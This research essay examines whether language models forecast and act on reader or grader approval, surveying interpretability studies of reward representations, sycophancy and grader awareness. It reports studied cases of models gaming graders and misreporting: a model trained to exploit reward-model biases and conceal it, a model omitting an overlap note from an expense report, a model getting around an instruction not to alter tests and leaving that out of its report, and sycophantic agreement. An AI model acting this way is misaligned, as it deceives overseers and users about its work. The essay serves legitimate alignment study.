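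These usually agree, but not for the cryptocurrency user. The candid warning is the better answer, and the model may be confident that it is right, but the user will probably dislike it. A reward model's score could be high or low, depending on whether the raters it imitates prefer frankness or encouragement. The score can also differ from quality for trivial reasons. In an example from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), a reward model scores a response higher when it has extra spaces between the words, but a language model acting as judge does not.

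A reward model usually learns from many raters, so its score reflects something like their average preference. If two users send the same message and receive the same reply, the reward model gives both replies the same score, even if one user welcomes the reply and the other resents it. A language model's forecast of that score is still an anticipated-effect representation when the reward model is the reader, as it is during training. Representations of quality and confidence don't count, because a model can estimate both without considering how anyone will react.

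### Feedback that matches the tone of the text

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to recover the training signal from activations. They trained four small models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. The preferred response was the more helpful and harmless one in one task and the more toxic one in another.

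The researchers took activations from the five layers that training had changed most, condensed them with sparse autoencoders, and trained probes to classify texts as rewarded or penalised. To get the texts, they had Llama 3 grade existing conversations for toxicity, danger and bias, then generated better and worse rewrites. The probes were right at least 99.8% of the time for every model and both tasks.

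A probe could have reached these scores by detecting toxicity. The better and worse rewrites differed in toxicity in both tasks, and the researchers swapped the labels in the second task because training there had rewarded toxic answers. A toxicity detector would therefore do as well on the second task as on the first if its sign were reversed. A single direction also accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe's inputs, as one would expect if the rewrites differed in some obvious way.

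Marks and colleagues define a learned feedback pattern as a change that training made to the activations. The natural control is to run the same procedure on the model before that training, but their main results don't include this comparison. If the earlier model also scored 99%, the probe would be detecting something the model had already learned in pretraining.

A third task used a finer-grained reward. The models continued film reviews, and the reward for a text was

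reward = clip(⅕ Σ *V*(*w*), −10, 10)

where *V*(*w*) is the average rating people gave the word *w*, from −4 for extremely negative to +4 for extremely positive, and "clip" keeps the total between −10 and 10. Probes predicted the ratings of individual words poorly. The rank correlation was 0.093 in the best of three models, and in the other two it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One probe gave "precious" −0.81, although its rating is 2.7. The probes did get the sign right for 76% to 92% of words. In this task, though, the reward is simply the sentiment of the text, so no probe could distinguish an expectation of reward from a reading of sentiment.

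### Confidence in being correct

For maths problems, developers often use a simpler reward: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let *x*ₜ be the question plus the first *t* steps of the model's answer. The value of *x*ₜ is the chance that the model will reach a correct answer from there:

*V*(*x*ₜ) = *P*(final answer correct | *x*ₜ)

A step that changes this chance produces a temporal-difference error,

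δₜ = γ*V*(*x*ₜ) − *V*(*x*ₜ₋₁)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The error is positive when a step makes success more likely than expected and negative when it makes success less likely.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both quantities in activations. They trained a small network to predict the value from an activation, then removed the inputs it weighted least. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in the activation were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. The researchers call these numbers "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that represent the value of a choice.

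Before the model begins its answer, value neurons predict only modestly well whether the answer will be correct. Across four models and two benchmarks, their average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. In the smallest model, question length predicted correctness better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Part of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks.

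A second set of "dopamine neurons" predicts the error δₜ. To obtain labels, Xu and colleagues stopped an answer at the end of each paragraph, let the model finish it several times, and counted how often it succeeded. In their examples, one neuron's activation peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Using the probe to choose among four candidates for each next step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on a maths benchmark, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

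To test whether the model relies on value neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Benchmark | Task | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

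Zeroing a random 1% of neurons in the same layer left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0%. So the chosen neurons matter for reasoning, but perhaps not because they represent reward. Disrupting the network has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and point out that the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons with unusually large activations, which the network might need for other reasons.

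The answer key determines the reward, so *V* is the same whoever asked the question, and even a perfect reading of it would not predict a reader's approval. A student who is certain that the answer is 5 may be annoyed to read the correct answer, 6, but the value neurons should still indicate a high chance of success.

A model trained with an answer key is rewarded exactly when its answer is correct, so its confidence in an answer always matches its expected reward. Separating the two requires a scorer that rewards something other than correctness.

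### A model trained to exploit its scorer

Anthropic created such a case in 2025 for an auditing game, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams discovered the aim. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

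Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later applied NLAs to this model. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even after a general prompt such as "What is your hidden goal?" Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

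AI agents also audited the model. Agents that could use an NLA traced the model's behaviour to known reward-model biases without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

The NLA verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some information about the Oxford documents before it saw any activation. It might therefore include the study in its description of an activation that encoded only chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this implicit knowledge and suggest that NLA training helps bring it out. That is useful for an auditor, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence that the model was representing reward models at that moment.

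*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B and found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active where the model applied a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging the user to vote. The feature was also active on the training documents about the biases. In the original Llama, however, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so the evidence connecting it with reward is only suggestive.

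The reproduced model also exploited biases that appeared in the documents but the researchers had left out of the later training, so it had learned more than a list of separate habits. But it could have learned one general rule, to do whatever the documents describe reward models as scoring highly, without estimating a score for each answer.

Neither the knowledge that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate nor the assumption that a user seeks validation is a forecast, because neither depends on the answer. The Llama feature does vary with the answer, but it would also do so if it represented only "this answer applies a bias". Even a real forecast of the score could be a poor forecast of the user's reaction. For example, a chocolate recipe that scores highly will disappoint a user who hates chocolate.

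A concept of reward is also unusually easy to find in the auditing game, because documents explained the scorer's preferences at length. *AuditBench* compared 56 models with hidden behaviours, which some had learned from documents and others from example conversations. Among models given the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, tools that read or changed activations raised an auditing agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour came from documents, but left it at about 34% when the behaviour came from conversations. Ordinary training on approval is more like learning from conversations, since the model mostly receives scores without explanations.

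Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested separately whether a representation of reward can change an answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They then edited NLA descriptions of one token in the system prompt, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and steered the model with the resulting difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector of the same kind.

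This is causal evidence about expected reward, but the prompt stated the reward rule, so the model did not have to predict anyone's judgement. It may have treated the rule as a second instruction about which number to give.

### Agreement, praise and the wish for approval

Sycophancy is what one would expect from a model that predicts approval and tries to get it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated it into sycophantic agreement, where the model endorses a false claim despite knowing the right answer, and sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user excessively. For instance, if a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, the model might agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. They compared both behaviours with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true.

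The researchers computed directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise from the activations at the end of the response. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout. Steering along one direction changed that behaviour and had little effect on the other two, and two smaller models gave the same result.

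These findings make it unlikely that the directions mainly encode expected approval. Agreement will probably please a user who is wrong as much as one who is right, at least until the user who is wrong discovers the mistake, and praise should please both. If the directions mainly encoded approval, they should therefore resemble one another. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the user's claim is true, which the model can assess without predicting the user's reaction. A small shared component might still encode approval, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions for styles of answering and did not measure any reader's reaction.

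A model that reasons before it answers can also come to agree with the user during its reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user shared doubts or personal circumstances, then asked a multiple-choice science question and suggested a wrong answer. One user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes.

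To find the sentence that committed a model to the wrong answer, Duszenko cut off its reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times. If *A*ₖ is the share of correct answers when the model continues from the first *k* sentences, the importance of sentence *k* is

*I*ₖ = *A*ₖ₋₁ − *A*ₖ

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points (*I*ₖ ≥ 0.5). In the tsunami example, the anchor gave the destruction of the village as a reason to lean towards tidal waves.

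A probe for predicting sycophancy was 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, where chance is 50%, and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning, although the 68% figure is consistent with at least one model leaning toward agreement earlier. Some of the later signal is also visible in the text. With a looser definition of an anchor, a classifier that used only word frequencies was 76% accurate on the Falcon model, compared with 67% for the probe. On the Llama model the probe was more accurate, at 92% compared with 77%, and on the two Qwen models the methods were within about three points of each other.

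If a forecast of approval causes this kind of agreement, researchers may have to look for it in the model's reasoning, because it may not exist at the end of the prompt. Duszenko's probes aren't trained to detect such a forecast. They are trained on labels for whether a sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and a model could write such a sentence because it trusts the user's suggestion. The anchors rarely mention pleasing anyone. In the Llama model, 41% of them constructed a false justification, and 6% put supporting the user ahead of being correct.

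In the experiments where steering with warm emotions made Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B more sycophantic, the researchers also tested approval-seeking more directly. They used stories to build directions for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, and averaged them into one direction, *k*. Steering with *k* raised the share of sycophantic answers to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma.

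But *k* also resembled *p*, the direction for warm emotions. To separate the two, the researchers removed the part of *k* that lay along *p*:

*m* = *k* − (*k* · *p*)*p*

Here *p* has length 1, so *m* is orthogonal to it. Steering Qwen with *m* left sycophancy at about 18%, slightly below its normal rate, and the answers stayed warm. When the researchers instead removed the approval-seeking part from the warm direction, the remainder still increased sycophancy, so they concluded that approval-seeking does not explain the effect.

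This subtraction treats everything the two directions share as warmth. If seeking approval makes a model flatter people partly by making it warmer, the test removes that part of the effect before measuring it. The stories also portrayed characters who want approval, and wanting approval is different from predicting whether someone will give it.

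## The grader as a reader

In reinforcement learning, the reader of a model's answer is often a grader, and many graders never reply. The conversation ends with the model's answer, and the score reaches the model only later, as a change to its weights. The grader's verdict is *s′*, and there is no next message *u′* in that conversation, so if a model's activations track the verdict, the model can't be predicting that message.

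Graders are easier to study than users in other ways too. An automated grader usually has the same instructions for every answer and has no mood, so researchers are less likely to mistake a reading of *s* for a forecast of *s′*. Its verdict is also recorded, whereas researchers have to ask users what they thought of an answer.

Other things can still be mistaken for a representation of the grader. Pretraining text includes essays followed by marks and code followed by reviews, so a model may have learned to anticipate verdicts to predict that text, and may still do so when no verdict will appear. The model's plan for its answer, or its confidence that the answer is correct, can also predict the score.

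Suppose a grader will score the cryptocurrency answer. The model might represent that a grader exists, that this grader rewards candid warnings, or that the warning it is writing will score well. Only the expected score depends on the answer, so only the expected score would be an anticipated-effect representation. The expected score should fall if the model writes congratulations instead, or if the same warning goes to a grader that rewards encouragement.

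### Unspoken awareness of a grader

The most detailed evidence comes from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on safety and capability tests. The researchers studied coding tasks from the training of a version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the final one. They took 50 random tokens from the model's text in each training episode, had an NLA describe the activations at those tokens, and had a judge check the descriptions for signs of grader awareness. A Claude model then reviewed the episode in context and decided whether it showed awareness that the model being trained had not put into words.

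Anthropic calls grader awareness nominal if the descriptions only note that a grader exists, and exploitative if they indicate that the model is considering how the grader will interpret its actions. The word "exploitative" suggests cheating, but as defined here, exploitative awareness also resembles predicting a reader's reaction more closely than nominal awareness does.

The researchers sorted their coding environments (types of task with their own scoring) by the risk that a model would exploit a language model grader. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), unspoken awareness occurred in about 24% of training episodes in the high-risk environments, with 6% exploitative.

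Rare errors could inflate such figures. In the procedure that Anthropic adapted, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed to detect whether a model suspects a test, one positive description out of 50 was enough to flag a transcript. If each description had a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning a grader, independently of the others, the share of episodes with at least one error would be

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

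The review in context should remove many of these errors. A constant error rate also wouldn't explain why high-risk environments differ from low-risk ones, so that difference is better evidence than the 24% figure.

Anthropic also checked the NLA with linear probes. They recorded the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared it with activations for longer versions that added, for instance, that a language model would grade the code on its style. They then measured how closely the activations at the same 50 tokens pointed in the resulting directions. Probe readings were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those, higher in the episodes that the NLA had marked as aware.

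The comparison within environments is more useful because high-risk tasks may contain more text about style and review. That comparison makes it unlikely that the theme of grading is an artifact of the NLA. Probes and the NLA's descriptions don't always agree, though. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a probe for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, correlated only weakly with the descriptions.

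Sparse autoencoders did not reveal grader awareness in either model. In Mythos Preview, one feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during a violation, but the researchers found no feature for a grader. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoders lack the right features or that its method of interpreting them is inadequate, since being graded is a complex concept made up of simpler ones. The activations may instead contain only the simpler concepts, such as testing, style and compliance, which the NLA combines into a sentence about a grader. The probes can't rule this out, because their directions would contain the same simpler concepts.

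Grader awareness increased during training in the high-risk environments, and the nominal kind rose more. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions. It also flagged more episodes over time, though far fewer than the NLA did. Anthropic isn't confident that the same trend holds for the final Mythos 5.

Written mentions of a grader did not grow in this way in the next version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that most long agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through many steps with tools, already mentioned a grader or reward at the start of reinforcement learning. The rate then stayed fairly constant when the researchers analyzed long and short episodes separately. They excluded episodes whose prompt described the grading. In environments that train alignment, helpfulness,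 honesty and harmlessness, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

The two results are compatible because one concerns mostly unspoken awareness and the other concerns written reasoning. Episode length may also matter, since written mentions of a grader can increase merely because longer episodes offer more opportunities for them. The NLA measurements always used 50 tokens, so they are less sensitive to length.

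In April 2026, Anthropic called unspoken grader awareness rare in the training of Mythos Preview. Two months later, it called such awareness prevalent in some of Mythos 5's environments. This is only weak evidence that the models differ, because the April system card presented two case studies and no rates.

The awareness also depends on the setting. Anthropic found little of it when Mythos 5 did real coding work inside the company. This finding and the agreement between the NLA and the probes are fairly strong evidence that the model's activations distinguish situations with a grader from situations without one.

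### What the grader rewards

To test whether these representations affect the text, Anthropic steered against them. The researchers computed three directions by contrasting plain code-writing with versions in which the Assistant was being graded, was exploiting a language-model judge, or was using a style that exploited the judge. They weakened each direction at every layer on a random sample of high-risk tasks, gently enough that output quality barely changed. The control was a direction computed from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

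Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for behaviour also fell, most of all with the most specific direction, which was about a style that exploits the judge.

Anthropic calls these effects primarily superficial. The steering changed how the model presented its work more than the content of its solutions, and the affected habits were not obviously desirable. Anthropic also saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. However, it didn't measure other effects of the steering or strengthen the directions to see whether the model would exploit graders more.

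The drop in reward suggests the model had connected graders with the traits they reward. But the most effective direction also contained the idea of a deliberate style. Weakening that idea could reduce stylistic flourishes even if the model does not represent a grader's taste.

In another experiment, the researchers made the user's messages in some training tasks more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The habits and the reward declined, but grader awareness, as measured by the NLA, fell only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also encourage the habits.

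Comparing a graded task with an ungraded one confuses what the grader likes with whether there is a grader at all. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) avoids this by comparing two kinds of grading. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. In each pair, a script would verify the answer to one prompt and a human would evaluate the answer to the other. The researchers averaged the difference in activations just before the response, then added this average to every token's activations at layer 36.

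Steering towards the script made the model more likely to choose murder and corporate espionage in fictional workplace scenarios. In text adventure games, the steered model sought power and caused physical harm more often, though it deceived less. Steering towards a human had the opposite effect in these tests. It also made the model more sycophantic on three benchmarks in earlier experiments, which the researchers trust less.

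The researchers think that steering along the direction shifts the model's persona broadly, perhaps towards that of a player in a game it should ruthlessly exploit, rather than only changing what the model expects a grader to reward. A change in expected rewards would explain why answers became warmer with a human grader, since people may give warm answers higher marks. But it wouldn't explain the murders, because there's no reason to expect a script that checks answers to reward them.

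One of their tests produced predictions about particular answers. It used TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people into common misconceptions. In some cases, the model identified the correct answer in its written reasoning but chose a misconception, on the grounds that trivia tests often count the misconception as right. Steering towards the script lowered the model's score and affected how often it gave answers it had identified as false. The model was predicting how its answer would be graded and letting that prediction override the answer it had identified as correct, but the prediction appeared in its written reasoning, so no probe was needed to find it.

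A reader's comment on the study points out that its prompts vary two things at once. A script usually checks whether an answer is correct, while a person may judge its overall quality. The commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations. Let *MC* and *MQ* be the average activations when a machine judges correctness or quality, and *HC* and *HQ* the averages when a human does. The direction for who grades and the direction for what they reward are then

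*e* = ½[(*MC* − *HC*) + (*MQ* − *HQ*)]

*k* = ½[(*MC* − *MQ*) + (*HC* − *HQ*)]

Their sum is *MC* − *HQ*, roughly the contrast in the original study. The original direction had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with *e* and 0.76 with *k*, so it contained a lot of both. Its similarity to a direction for merely mentioning grading was zero.

The commenter then removed the overlap between *e* and *k* and steered with what was left of each. The first number in each table cell is for steering towards a human or quality, and the second is for steering towards a machine or correctness. For the random direction, the order has no meaning. The last column comes from tasks with a stated grading rule and gives the gap between an answer's score under that rule and its general quality.

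| Direction | Murder | Leaking information | Gap between score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Who grades | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| What they reward | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

Steering along the random direction changed the rate of leaking by 46 percentage points, so the results for murder and leaking are hard to interpret. The gap between score and quality is more informative because the random direction hardly changed it. Steering towards a machine grader widened this gap from 8 to 30, while steering towards correctness widened it only from 11 to 16. Qwen apparently wrote more for the score when it represented the grader as a machine, and the machine's emphasis on correctness explains little of this.

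The study therefore shows that information about the grader, beyond its existence, can change an answer. But the researchers computed the steering vector before any answer began and added the same vector at every token, so it can't have contained a judgement of a particular sentence.

### Whether this answer will please the grader

The closest thing to a model predicting a grader's verdict appears in a few NLA descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example in which the model was auditing expenses and found that one receipt had triggered several overlapping rules, so adding the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model decided to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", though neither the prompt nor the model's text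 had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

If those descriptions are accurate, the model estimated, before it wrote the report, how a grader would react to a particular choice. That estimate would be an anticipated-effect representation. But this is a single episode, and the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. To show that the estimate caused the omission, researchers would have to change the estimate and see whether the model then included the note.

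Anthropic describes a similar case in Mythos 5, which relied on a reference solution it found in its working files and justified the choice as ordinary engineering. The NLA described reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice'". This concerns how the text will look to a reader, although the model may only have been representing that its justification was an excuse.

In one of the two case studies from Mythos Preview, the model got around an instruction not to alter its tests. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, including some where the model was still deciding whether to take this step. The worries about a penalty that Anthropic quotes came immediately afterwards, so they can't have influenced the decision, though they might have influenced the final report, which didn't mention the violation. The prompt also specified what would earn reward, so the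 model didn't have to infer that a grader existed.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own answer to a sum instead of the result from a rigged tool. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the misreported number. From this timing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

A model can also represent a grader's verdict in a conversation that seems to concern only the user. In a test of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, a simulated user grew heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and suggesting that they turn to friends, family and a therapist. Anthropic found descriptions such as "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. The descriptions were accurate, since the conversation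 was a test that another model judged.

This makes it harder to find a model's forecasts of how users will react. Many probing studies use artificial conversations, which a model may represent as graded exercises. A signal that the response will be well received could then refer to an imagined grader instead of the user. The two readers may want the same thing, as they probably did here, but a grader could favour the candid cryptocurrency warning that the user would resent.

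The grader a model imagines may also not exist. In a transcript from outside training, where Opus 5 had broken a rule about web access, Anthropic found descriptions of the model speculating about how a grader would view its actions. A model could still forecast the verdict of a grader that doesn't exist, but researchers would have no score to compare the forecast with.

### How far to trust the descriptions

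Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on ordinary text and had another model check each claim in its descriptions against the text. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

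By these standards, "someone will grade this" is more credible than "the grader is lenient", because being graded is a theme that recurred across many tokens in the Mythos Preview episode, while the grader's leniency is a detail. The closer a description comes to predicting a verdict, the less support it gets from what researchers know about the errors.

The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether a description is true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting a false one, but the results are too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French does little harm to the reconstruction, so the text doesn't seem to depend on a hidden code. All the error rates are for claims about the visible text, which researchers can check, and they may not apply to claims about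 what the model expects a grader to think.

For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found better support by changing the situation. The NLA detected more awareness in tests than in ordinary use, and less after they made the test prompts more realistic. Steering on evaluation awareness also moved the measurements in the expected direction. These patterns held even in transcripts where the model almost never wrote about being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These results support descriptions of the kind of situation a model thinks it is in, but not predictions of a verdict.

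The verbalizer and the model that reviews its descriptions are both versions of Claude, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same objection to the evaluators in that card, which come largely from the same model family. If Claude models tend to treat artificial tasks as graded, the verbalizer might add a grader to its description, and the reviewer might judge it plausible. The linear probes are less exposed to this problem because no model has to interpret their output, but they measured whether the situation involved grading, not what the grader would decide.

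The grader's recorded scores would allow a more direct check. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 counts references to a grader but doesn't compare predicted verdicts with actual ones. If descriptions of a lenient grader appeared mostly before answers that scored higher than their quality warranted, that would be the first evidence that these descriptions track *s′*.

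## Whether a forecast or a habit chooses the words

Even if Claude Opus 5 did forecast a lenient grader in the expense audit, it may have left out its planned note for another reason. The claim that a model picks its words for their effect on a reader has three parts:

1. While it writes, the model represents how the reader is likely to react.
2. That representation changes with the wording.
3. The model produces one wording rather than another because of the reaction it represents.

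Suppose π₀(*r* | *c*) is the probability that the model would write reply *r* if the reader's reaction played no part, and *A*(*c*, *r*) is the approval that its activations predict for that reply. A model that used its forecast might then write *r* with probability

π(*r* | *c*) ∝ π₀(*r* | *c*) · e^(β*A*(*c*, *r*))

where β is the weight the forecast carries. If *A* is the same for every reply, it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor and cancels out. A model that represented only that the cryptocurrency user is irritable, and will dislike any answer, would be in this position. If *A* is high for the congratulations and low for the warning but β is zero, the forecast may be perfectly accurate and still have no influence.

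A forecast of the reader's reaction could influence the reply one token at a time, for example by making "Congratulations" a more likely first word than "Before". The model could therefore fit the formula without composing several replies and comparing them.

Models can represent something relevant without acting on it. Qwen2.5-3B encoded whether people wanted recognition for what they had made, but it often gave them feedback they hadn't requested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap for outcomes that models prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in response to pairs of prompts that differed only in what success would bring about, such as how many lives it would save in a given country. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome then compared the two pieces of work. The models did not produce better work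 when success would bring about an outcome they preferred.

### How training on approval can leave a habit

Reinforcement learning can produce the same probabilities without any forecast. Developers often reward good replies while penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier probabilities, π₀. If *R*(*c*, *r*) is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

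π*(*r* | *c*) ∝ π₀(*r* | *c*) · e^(*R*(*c*, *r*)/τ)

This is the formula for the forecasting model, with the reward from training in place of predicted approval. But the trained model doesn't have to compute *R* when it writes. The raters or the reward model evaluated replies during training, and the updates adjusted the weights to make well-rewarded replies likely. The model may congratulate an excited user without predicting how the user will react.

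*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, stresses that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. One of its examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race. A coding model might likewise learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without representing who checks the results.

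A trained habit can depend on the user's mood, what they seem to want and the stage of the conversation. The reinforcement-trained persuaders may have learned a habit of this kind. A reply that suits its reader is therefore poor evidence that the model predicted the reader's reaction.

### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects the food, or because pressing has become automatic. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an action as goal-directed if the animal represents the goal in memory while performing it, and as a habit if it doesn't.

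Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished forecast from habit by making the food unpleasant. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. When both groups could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

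Later tests confirmed that the control group had acquired an equally strong aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Pressing also produced no food in the final test, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less from an unpleasant result. The change in pressing had to come from what they already knew about which food the lever produced.

Reinforcement learning gives a simple version of the two processes. A goal-directed learner works out the value of an action *a* from its possible outcomes *o*:

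*Q*(*a*) = Σₒ *p*(*o* | *a*) *V*(*o*)

A habitual learner stores a single number for the action and adjusts it after each reward:

*H*(*a*) ← *H*(*a*) + α[reward − *H*(*a*)]

where α is the learning rate. When *V*(food) falls, *Q*(press) falls at once, but *H*(press) stays the same until the rat presses again and experiences the new result. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that animals tend to behave in the goal-directed way after moderate training and in the habitual way after extensive training. This isn't a law, however. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions remained goal-directed even after extensive training. The two kinds of control can also contribute to the same action, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out, so the answer may be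 a matter of degree.

Behaviour that persists after devaluation is harder to interpret than behaviour that changes. In some experiments, after only a day of training, participants ate one snack until they were full, and many kept pressing the key that earned it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Among 107 participants, apparently habitual pressing was much rarer, and was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. Three days of training produced no more of it than one day.

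To apply this test to flattery, researchers would have to convince a model that the reader no longer likes being flattered, without rewarding it for any new replies, and see whether the flattery stopped. Stating this in the prompt would not work well, because "I hate being flattered" is also an instruction, and the model may stop flattering out of a habit of following instructions. A model trained on human writing could also stop because that is how similar texts usually continue. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this kind of extrapolation from training text.

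### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues changed the value of an outcome through training rather than through the prompt. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their experiment kept the grader but changed what it rewards, whereas the steering against grader awareness in Mythos 5 weakened the idea of a grader altogether.

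The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos, describing a world in which an OpenAI grader rewards a particular style of code. They then trained the model under study to predict the documents' text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the training gives the model a new belief without practice in the behaviour. Training also avoids some problems with prompts, because the beliefs are often implausible and a model that reads them in its prompt may disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one transcript from a prompt-based version, the model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

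Changing one belief turned out not to be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, it may infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted them. The researchers therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences and trained a second copy of the model on the reverse. If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *D* the other authority, the gap is

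gap = rate of *f* when *G* wants *f* and *D* wants the opposite − rate of *f* when *G* wants the opposite and *D* wants *f*

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. For comparisons across styles, the researchers take the log-odds of each rate before subtracting, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. They used three choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which served as a control because a model should have little reason to care about it.

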